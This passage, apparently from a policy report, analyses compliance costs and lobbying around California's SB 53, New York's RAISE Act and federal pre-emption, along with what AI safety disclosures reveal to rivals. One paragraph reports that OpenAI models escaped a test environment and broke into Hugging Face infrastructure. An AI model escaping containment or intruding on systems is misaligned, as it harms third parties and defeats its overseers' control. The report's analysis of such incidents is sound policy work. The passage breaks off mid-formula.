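Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as companies subject to SB 53's full duties. xAI probably belongs on the list too, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and xAI's parent, SpaceX, earns far more than the $500 million threshold. Even a company the size of Microsoft is covered only if it has also passed the computing threshold. Brookings doubted that any model had passed it, but the law firm Kilpatrick (2025) reported independent analysts' estimates that a small number already had.

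The lighter duties fall on developers that have passed the computing threshold but not the revenue one. Few firms can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training while selling so little, so this group should consist mainly of new laboratories with rich investors. Anthropic may have been close to this group at the start of 2025, when its annual run rate had just reached $1 billion and its revenue for the previous year was lower. These laboratories are the entrants that the argument about cost is meant to protect, and they would need a few hours to write down the seven facts they must publish about a new model.

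The laws' most expensive duty may have little to do with disclosure. *More on SB 53* notes that most of the law's protections for whistleblowers apply to frontier developers of every size. An employee who faces dismissal after reporting a danger can get a court order blocking it on a fairly low standard of proof, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. *More on SB 53* predicts that employees will use this to protect themselves from layoffs. Being unable to dismiss someone would hurt a laboratory of twenty people more than it would hurt Google. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Privacy Committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), and a small laboratory has few of them. California also protected whistleblowers in general before SB 53, so only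 the added protections create a new cost.

### Three states, nearly one law

Start-ups often complain less about any single law than about having to obey several. Fortune's article gives the example of a hiring tool that must satisfy California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's bias audits, each with its own definitions. The burden is real but comes from laws about particular uses of AI.

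Frontier developers face largely similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's amended law replaces the required "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework", the term California uses. Morrison Foerster expects the changes to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. A company that has written its framework for California should therefore need only modest changes for New York and Illinois.

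New York still allows 72 hours to report an incident where California normally allows 15 days. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the shorter deadline will make companies escalate incidents faster. A company can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, but it then needs somebody on call at weekends. Large developers must also help cover the New York Department of Financial Services' costs of handling their disclosure statements, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes. If those costs matched the $2 million a year that California's Department of Justice expected, and five companies split them equally, each would pay $400,000. This would burden the smallest company most, but the state could avoid that by charging in proportion to revenue.

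A single federal law might not be cheaper. A discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would have stopped states from passing new laws on AI development for three years, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*. It would also have required frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to be audited twice a year, twice as often as Illinois requires.

### Customers, lawyers and the written record

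Brookings expects risk assessments and transparency reports to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, even for start-ups that the law exempts. It says some venture capital investors worry that this could raise costs for the companies they back, while others see mature governance as a sign of readiness and stability.

Answering customers' questions takes more work as a firm gains customers, unlike complying with a statute. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue answers 30 security and safety questionnaires a year, each taking ten hours of staff time at $200 an hour. It would spend $60,000, or 1.2% of its revenue, more than four times the share that Rinehart's highest estimate implies for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. A leading company can send all its customers the same published system card. These indirect costs could therefore burden small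 firms more than the laws themselves do, though mainly firms that sell AI products to businesses. Some customers would have asked these questions without the laws.

Companies must also consider who might read their documents later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) welcomes the written record that SB 53 creates because regulators can use it if a company's safety claims turn out to be wrong. The critic in *More on SB 53* worries that the record could be used against companies in this way. SB 53 requires regular briefings to a company's board about whistleblowers' reports, and in a lawsuit these could show that directors knew of a problem. A company that expects this will pay lawyers to check each document and will probably write down less, which would raise the cost of disclosure and reduce what anyone learns from it.

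*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* does not estimate the staff time involved, but it suggests that developers could reduce it by basing public reports on redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already send to the state.

### Open-weight developers in Europe

The cost argument is strongest in Europe, where the heavier duties have no revenue exemption. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would spend 7% of its revenue on compliance under Rinehart's highest estimate and 50% under the high assumption. The code of practice allows small and medium-sized firms simpler ways to comply, so the burden should be lighter than that, but it would still fall on firms that have almost no such duties under American law. Mistral, the French developer, is on Epoch AI's list of companies with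 models above the European threshold.

Many challengers release their models' weights for anyone to download, partly to win users from better-known rivals. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from its technical documentation requirements, though they must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

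Open-weight developers must do more of their safety work before release than their closed competitors, including testing what happens when users remove the safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, tighten its filters and withdraw the model after release, but a company that has published the weights can do none of this for the copies other people run.

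*More on SB 53* raises a similar worry about California's law. Developers must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the critic fears that the original developer could be responsible for changes made by unaffiliated third parties. The more natural reading is that the duty falls on the frontier developer that releases the modified version. A sentence excluding third-party changes, as the critic proposes, would have removed the doubt with no downside.

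### The first year of compliance

A large developer that releases four new models a year must produce about nine main documents for California: one framework, four model reports and four confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Five to eight such companies would produce 45 to 72 documents a year, 20 to 32 of them confidential. Many of the model reports would have existed anyway as system cards.

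The first serious dispute about compliance concerns OpenAI. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that had supported SB 53, says OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

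OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. That answer is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If California treated the three releases as three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, or 1% of the cost of a $300 million training programme.

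The dispute also shows that companies largely set their own compliance costs. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" and that the law only makes companies follow them. If OpenAI had promised less, it would have had less to publish and less to be accused of. A newcomer that crossed the threshold could keep its costs down by writing a modest framework, though other companies would learn little from it.

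Incident reporting seems to have cost even less. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require somebody to have been harmed, and legislators had narrowed them in this way shortly before passing the bill. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

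OpenAI did face legal costs in California, however. The state's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Answering a subpoena could easily cost more than writing a framework, and none of the estimates above include it. The department says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws. Investigations are likely to cost most where something has gone wrong, so they should burden newcomers less than a fixed annual duty would.

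### How the bill could grow

During the debate over SB 53, supporters wrote to legislators that the bill would put no burden on smaller companies and that large ones already did most of what it required. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the bill's protocols would create a heavy administrative burden for start-ups. Both letters appear in an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and both partly describe outdated versions of the bill. The Chamber objected to a $100 million computing threshold that the bill no longer contained. Its complaint about start-ups would have been fair if the bill had not already included a revenue exemption. The supporters overlooked the incident reports and whistleblower rules that apply to small frontier developers.

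According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators had already reduced the bill's cost by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits that were to start in 2030. Under the original threshold, a developer with $100 million in revenue would have paid 1.4% of it at Rinehart's highest estimate and 10% at the high assumption.

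Those choices are easy to reverse. Illinois added yearly audits in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026), and they begin two years before California's would have. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers. Legislators removed an earlier provision that let the attorney general change those definitions by regulation, so a lower threshold would need a new law. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Ziosi and colleagues still count which companies should be subject to such rules, and how detailed their frameworks should be, among the choices that will shape the system for years. They also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which would mean more reports than it gets now.

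Audits would matter most if they applied to small developers. Suppose an audit takes four specialists eight weeks at $500 an hour, or $640,000. That is 0.13% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 3.2% for one with $20 million in revenue. The governor's November recommendations include mandatory third-party oversight. If the state kept the present threshold, a new developer would not have to pay for audits until it reached $500 million in revenue, but if the state used a computing threshold alone, as the EU does, a developer could need an audit before it had any revenue.

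## Did the leading AI companies shape the rules?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Supporting that accusation would take evidence in the record that leading companies lobbied for a rule, that legislators changed the text at their request, and that the result burdened rivals more than it burdened the leading companies. The burden on rivals matters most for concentration, because a company can get a law softened for its own convenience without hurting its competitors.

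### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047 began in 2024 as a much more demanding bill than SB 53. An early version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review yearly reports in which developers certified their compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed outside audits from 2028.

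In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials should not judge a company's safety plan before any harm had occurred. It asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and to delete a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models, saying the rule was unrelated to catastrophic risk. The pricing request is the easiest to suspect of self-interest, because uniform prices could have helped newcomers that buy computing power from the same suppliers as the leaders.

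Legislators met some of these demands in August. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that they replaced the division with a board inside an existing agency. Dario Amodei then told Governor Newsom in a letter from Anthropic (2024) that legislators had adopted many of the company's amendments and rejected many others. He thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was "not certain of this". The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) attributed stronger support for the bill to Anthropic.

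Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom CalMatters (2024) had listed among the bill's opponents. The group recommended disclosure and incident reporting, and legislators based SB 53 partly on its report.

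SB 53 left out the yearly audits, duties before training, shutdown requirement and fines tied to computing cost that were in the earlier bill, SB 1047 (ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). If the computing for a model cost $300 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $30 million for a first offence and $90 million for later ones. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

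The table compares both bills with Anthropic's 2024 requests. Its sources are the company's letters, the law firm's list, TechRepublic's report and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, as passed | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Company writes it, under a legal duty of care | Company writes and publishes it; the state does not set its content | As Anthropic requested |
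| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No request | No |
| Quality of the plan affects liability after a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No such rule |
| Exemption for adapting another firm's model | Below $10 million | Below $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | No such exemption |

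SB 53 also matches the letter on smaller points. Companies may publish a redacted safety plan if they keep the original for five years, and the law excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

But legislators did not adopt everything Anthropic wanted. They left out the liability rule, which the company had called the core of its proposal and which would have exposed it to lawsuits. They also left out its exemption for adapting models, which would have protected small firms from SB 53's ambiguity over fine-tuning. SB 53 is therefore easier on the largest developers than Anthropic's proposal, and less clear for small ones about fine-tuning.

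The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic caused the changes, since the expert group also favoured disclosure over detailed technical rules. Correspondence between legislators and companies might settle the question, but it is not public. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, did not respond to its request for documents, and that officials withheld them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

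### The last cuts, and a request to cover small firms

In September 2025 legislators narrowed SB 53 again, "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped audits, cut fines and raised the revenue threshold. The earlier version would also have made public companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the final law, companies must still write these assessments but give the state only confidential summaries, so newcomers can't read them.

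The request closest to classic regulatory capture came from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They complained that SB 53 put its main duties only on large developers, and asked legislators to regulate by a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a small company, had built an influential model, and quoted the governor's experts, who had warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics.

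The safety argument was reasonable, but accepting it would have made newcomers pay for compliance, and legislators kept the exemption. The groups also asked for time to correct violations and for limits on a developer's responsibility when others modify its model. They therefore had aims other than burdening small firms, and may not have intended that at all.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation. It prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to report evidence of increased danger even if no one had been hurt yet. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill.

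Technology groups lobbied against the bill and kept pressing Governor Hochul after it passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In December she proposed replacing the entire text with California's, nearly verbatim, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version dropped the prohibition on releasing dangerous models and would require companies to report most incidents only after they had caused harm.

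City & State (2025) reports that New York's legislative leaders won some concessions before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, including keeping the 72-hour deadline. But Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that venture capitalists had applied a lot of pressure. The newspaper estimated that the industry-friendly provisions New York borrowed were about 95% identical to California's text.

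The companies did not simply dictate the new text, though. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, Lapowsky quotes sources who said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. After Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the closer match with California because companies working in several states would face fewer differences.

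Both sides also raised money for Governor Hochul. The American Prospect stressed that technology interests had held fundraisers for her in the weeks before the rewrite. But Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, had co-hosted one that raised about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish whether the money, the advertising or a wish for matching laws persuaded her.

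Hochul's rewrite eased the rules for some newcomers as well as the leaders. It spared well-funded laboratories with little revenue and omitted a clause covering companies that train small models on the output of large ones, as DeepSeek reportedly did. Challengers often use that technique because it is cheap. One of Lapowsky's sources objected on safety grounds that the change let China "off the hook", but dropping the clause also made it easier to compete with the leaders.

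### Who fought the laws, and what they spent

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed SB 1047, arguing that its costs would hurt start-ups and that fear of liability would discourage open-source releases. Microsoft lobbied against it too, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, supported the bill. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53. Labour unions, AI safety groups and a few small AI firms, such as Elicit, which makes a research assistant, also supported it.

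The table shows what some of the companies and their allies spent. The state and campaign figures come from the San Francisco Public Press and Lapowsky. The federal figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, and from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

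| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lobbying on SB 53 in California | $200,000 |
| American Innovators Network, backed by a16z | Opposing AI regulation in New York, 2025 | More than $300,000 |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | About $5 million |
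| Google | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Meta | Two super PACs | $65 million |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC | Funds from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million |

Leading the Future attacked Bores in advertisements when he ran for Congress. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups are trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. The article calls OpenAI a backer, but the other accounts name Brockman as the donor.

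Federal lobbying by major AI companies is rising fast, although the published totals don't agree. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent only $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic outspent Nvidia, so the three companies' total is unlikely to have reached $6.1 million on the same basis. The two counts probably include different payments.

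These federal sums are weak evidence of how much the companies spend to influence disclosure laws, because they also lobby on matters such as data centres. The campaign money is better evidence. Meta's $65 million would cover six and a half years of compliance with SB 53, even assuming a high cost of $10 million a year. A company spending that much is probably trying to prevent stricter laws or win on several issues at once, not just to avoid writing safety reports.

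### A law they could live with, or a law they fought?

On one reading, the incumbents got a mild law that mostly required what they already did and made them look responsible. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise existing practices, and Newsom presented the law as a model for the country. A mild law can also prevent a stricter one. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models, and one of Lapowsky's sources said a law intended as a floor had suddenly become the ceiling.

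Opponents of this reading point out that most incumbents fought even the mild laws, and firms don't usually fight barriers that protect them. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged critics of the bill to withdraw their claim that it would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly.

OpenAI's opposition is good evidence that it did not expect to profit from the bill, but a rule can keep newcomers out even when incumbents oppose it. Suppose a rule costs a leading company $10 million a year. Without the rule, there is a 5% chance each year that a newcomer takes $100 million of the company's profit, and the rule halves that chance. The rule then saves the company an average of $2.5 million a year, so the company loses $7.5 million overall and lobbies against the rule, even though it deters entry. SB 1047 might have deterred well-funded new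 laboratories in this way, because they would have owed yearly audits before they had much revenue. SB 53 is unlikely to, because it exempts them from nearly all of its expensive requirements.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 needs a different explanation. The company already published a safety framework and system cards, and it told Newsom in 2024 that some companies had adopted no such policy and others were vague about theirs. A law that made everyone publish would require more new work from those companies than from Anthropic. Anthropic could have supported the law because it cared about safety or because it wanted its rivals to meet the same requirements, and its support doesn't show which motive was stronger. Either way, the rivals it had in mind were other large developers.

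The evidence that the industry weakened the laws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it used them to exclude newcomers. The changes in both states mostly removed duties, and the new thresholds exempted more young companies. But the cuts also made the laws less useful to newcomers, because they reduced the information available to anyone outside the leading companies.

### The bid for federal rules

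The dispute moved to Washington in 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had already asked for a national approach in *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024). The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

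Pre-emption would come with new obligations for the companies. The House draft includes twice-yearly audits, and a Senate draft would add a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both would place a heavier burden on companies than SB 53. But state laws may also become stricter. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, and Hochul suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A company that expects many states to tighten their rules might accept one stricter federal law in exchange for pre-emption.

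In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who specialises in corruption and monopoly, argues that AI companies are trying to escape ordinary law by seeking pre-emption, a regulator of their own and immunity from antitrust law. She thinks companies find a new regulator far easier to control than existing institutions. She wants enforcement spread among state attorneys general and private lawsuits, so that a company that captured the federal government would still face them.

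Her argument against a single regulator is strong, since fifty states are harder to capture than one agency. Her claim that the companies want to be free of liability fits some better than others. Google, Meta and OpenAI cited fear of liability among their objections to SB 1047, whereas Anthropic asked for companies to be liable after a catastrophe and did not get this in SB 53.

### The antitrust waiver

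The joint slowdown that Amodei proposed in September could break antitrust law, because it would have competitors agree to hold back their products. He therefore asked the American government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

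The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives who separately recommend the same policy have not necessarily made one, although public statements can be a way of signalling one. The suit illustrates a problem that Felstead described a year earlier in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025): the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the law would allow it. The American agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors also lapsed in 2024.

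Teachout replies that companies can share safety information without colluding. Recent experience supports her. In 2025, without a waiver, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information. A joint slowdown is different because it restricts what companies produce, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. A waiver would therefore make little difference to sharing test results. It would mainly help companies agree on the pace of development, which is the kind of agreement customers and newcomers have most reason to worry about.

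### Private exchange and public disclosure

Sharing information under a waiver would affect competition differently from a disclosure mandate. Felstead lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of their information sharing are public. What one member tells the others may help those five large companies, but a newcomer could read it only if it were published.

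In the entry model, an exempt newcomer expects a profit of 15 and enters if the large developers publish their research. If they share it only among themselves, the newcomer expects a loss of 10 and stays out. Sharing may also improve the large developers' products enough to cut the newcomer's expected earnings from 100 to 90, which would increase its expected loss to 20.

Publication can also help companies coordinate, as it seems to have done for Danish concrete producers. But it lets customers, newcomers and antitrust officials see the same figures as the companies, so they may notice if competition weakens. Under a private exchange, they would have to rely on the participants or an official observer.

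There is a good reason to keep some safety information private at first. If a laboratory finds a way to make several companies' models help with a cyberattack, publishing it immediately would tell attackers before anyone could fix the fault. The expert group behind SB 53 recommended warning the companies able to fix such a fault before disclosing it more widely. Smaller developers would need the warning as much as the leaders would, since an attacker could use the same method on their models. Private cooperation could also help smaller developers. Felstead suggests that companies could pool computing power for safety work, including with laboratories that can't afford enough of their own.

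A waiver could allow this without giving the leaders a lasting advantage if it were open to any developer with an affected model, required publication once the fault was fixed, and did not cover prices, release dates or plans for computing power. A waiver that let companies agree on how fast to develop their models would need a different justification, because publishing the agreement afterwards would not make up for the models customers had gone without.

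## Do AI safety disclosures tell rivals anything useful?

Pennsylvania's gas companies could copy one another because the state made them publish their recipes. AI safety documents contain few recipes, but rivals can learn even from a document without any. If a developer announces that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems but publishes nothing about how it trained the model, a rival still learns that such a model can be built, and probably that it has fallen behind the developer.

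A safety disclosure can leak information in two ways. It can do so directly, by including details about methods or performance, such as a training technique or a test score. It can also do so indirectly, because dangerous abilities tend to appear in more advanced models, so a warning about them suggests that the developer has made progress. A company can redact a training technique, but it can't hide this sign of progress without withdrawing the warning.

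### What the Mythos announcement gave away

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model off general sale but gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

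Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview revealed a good deal about the model's performance. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model. The system card ran to 244 pages, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Rivals can normally test a new model on the day it comes out, but here they got detailed results for a model they could not buy.

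Rivals learned much less about how Anthropic had built the model. The company attributed the hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, without explaining how it had trained that skill. This is mildly useful to rivals, because it suggests they don't need to look for a special training method. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, came to a similar view a few weeks later. According to The Decoder, it thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy.

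Anthropic also published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A competitor could check whether its own model finds the same flaws, which would help it measure the model but not improve it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but when Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

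The most reusable methods in these publications concern safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how the company checks customers' identities, gives less restricted models to those who prove more about themselves, and may limit access where it cannot see how a customer uses the model. A newcomer could copy that scheme. OpenAI also disclosed that it had rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cyber capability. Competitors can learn from that rating how strong the model is, but not how to match it. The publications contain little that would help a rival train a better model.

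### What a company may black out

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, among other things, without prior official approval. They must describe and justify what they removed only as far as they can without revealing the secret. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, so the exemption covers what a newcomer would most like to read.

A recent assessment shows how much a developer might want to withhold, since much of what the assessor saw amounts to a research plan. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future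 model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to cut "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The arrangement was voluntary, so SB 53's rules on redaction did not apply, but Anthropic's stated reason would easily fit the law's trade-secret exemption.

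Anthropic's redactions left some useful facts in place. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. One researcher told METR that setting up each idea once took a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that AI help had led staff to try far more ideas. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it should spend more on AI research tools. It would not learn how Anthropic's tools work or what might stop the acceleration, because Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks, which could have helped a rival decide where to spend its money.

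Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring and a staff survey, all of which it only summarised. A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. SB 53 asks large developers for summaries of their risk assessments, so a company can leave out a great deal without having a redaction to explain.

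A public summary can also be more reassuring than the private original. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

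### When a warning reveals a lead

Other developers can learn from METR's verdict that Anthropic is moving faster, even though the evidence behind it is redacted. Before Mythos, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that sharing test results before a model's release could reveal coming products to competitors, and that a developer that learned it was behind might cut its safety work to catch up.

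Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, turns the worry into a game between two laboratories. Laboratory A has just tested a model and knows three things that Laboratory B does not:

- whether the test found a dangerous ability
- whether A has reached an advanced stage, with a lead that B could still close
- what a warning would cost A, including the work of checking it and removing sensitive details

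A can warn only if the test found a danger, because the warning comes with evidence that others can verify. The warning contains no methods or scores, so it can leak information only indirectly. Defenders use it to fix the weakness. B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for instance by starting a training run earlier.

A warning gives B a reason to slow down and a reason to hurry. It confirms that the technology is dangerous, and B would suffer too in an industry-wide accident. But it also makes it more likely that A is advanced, and catching up is worth more to B if A has a lead to contest. Suppose speeding up costs B 4 in total, counting the extra risk, and gains it 10 if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. If B puts the chance that A is advanced at *m*, speeding up is worth 10*m* − 4 on average, so B does it only when *m* is above 0.4.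 Ding calls this threshold *u*. In general

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

where c is the cost of speeding up, h is the extra risk cost once a danger is confirmed, and v_H and v_L are what catching up is worth when A is advanced and when it is not.

Laboratory A gains *b* from warning of a danger, mainly because an accident that would also hurt A becomes less likely. It loses *k* by issuing the warning, and a further *K* if its rival, B, speeds up. *K* is larger for an advanced laboratory (K_H) than for one that is not advanced (K_L), because the advanced one has a lead to protect. If B speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, A warns only when *k* is less than *b* − *Kx*. An advanced laboratory might therefore stay silent about a danger that a less advanced one with the same *k* would disclose. B knows this, so it does not take a warning as proof that A is ahead.

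Suppose 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories (q = 0.6), with u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and b = 1.4. The cost *k* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and C = 4.

If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn whenever the cost was below 1.4, which is 35% of the time. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, more than B's threshold, and B would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4 and would never warn. All the warnings would come from laboratories with no lead, and B would have no reason to hurry. The only stable outcome lies between these, with B speeding up after some warnings. Ding shows that it does so with probability b/b†, where

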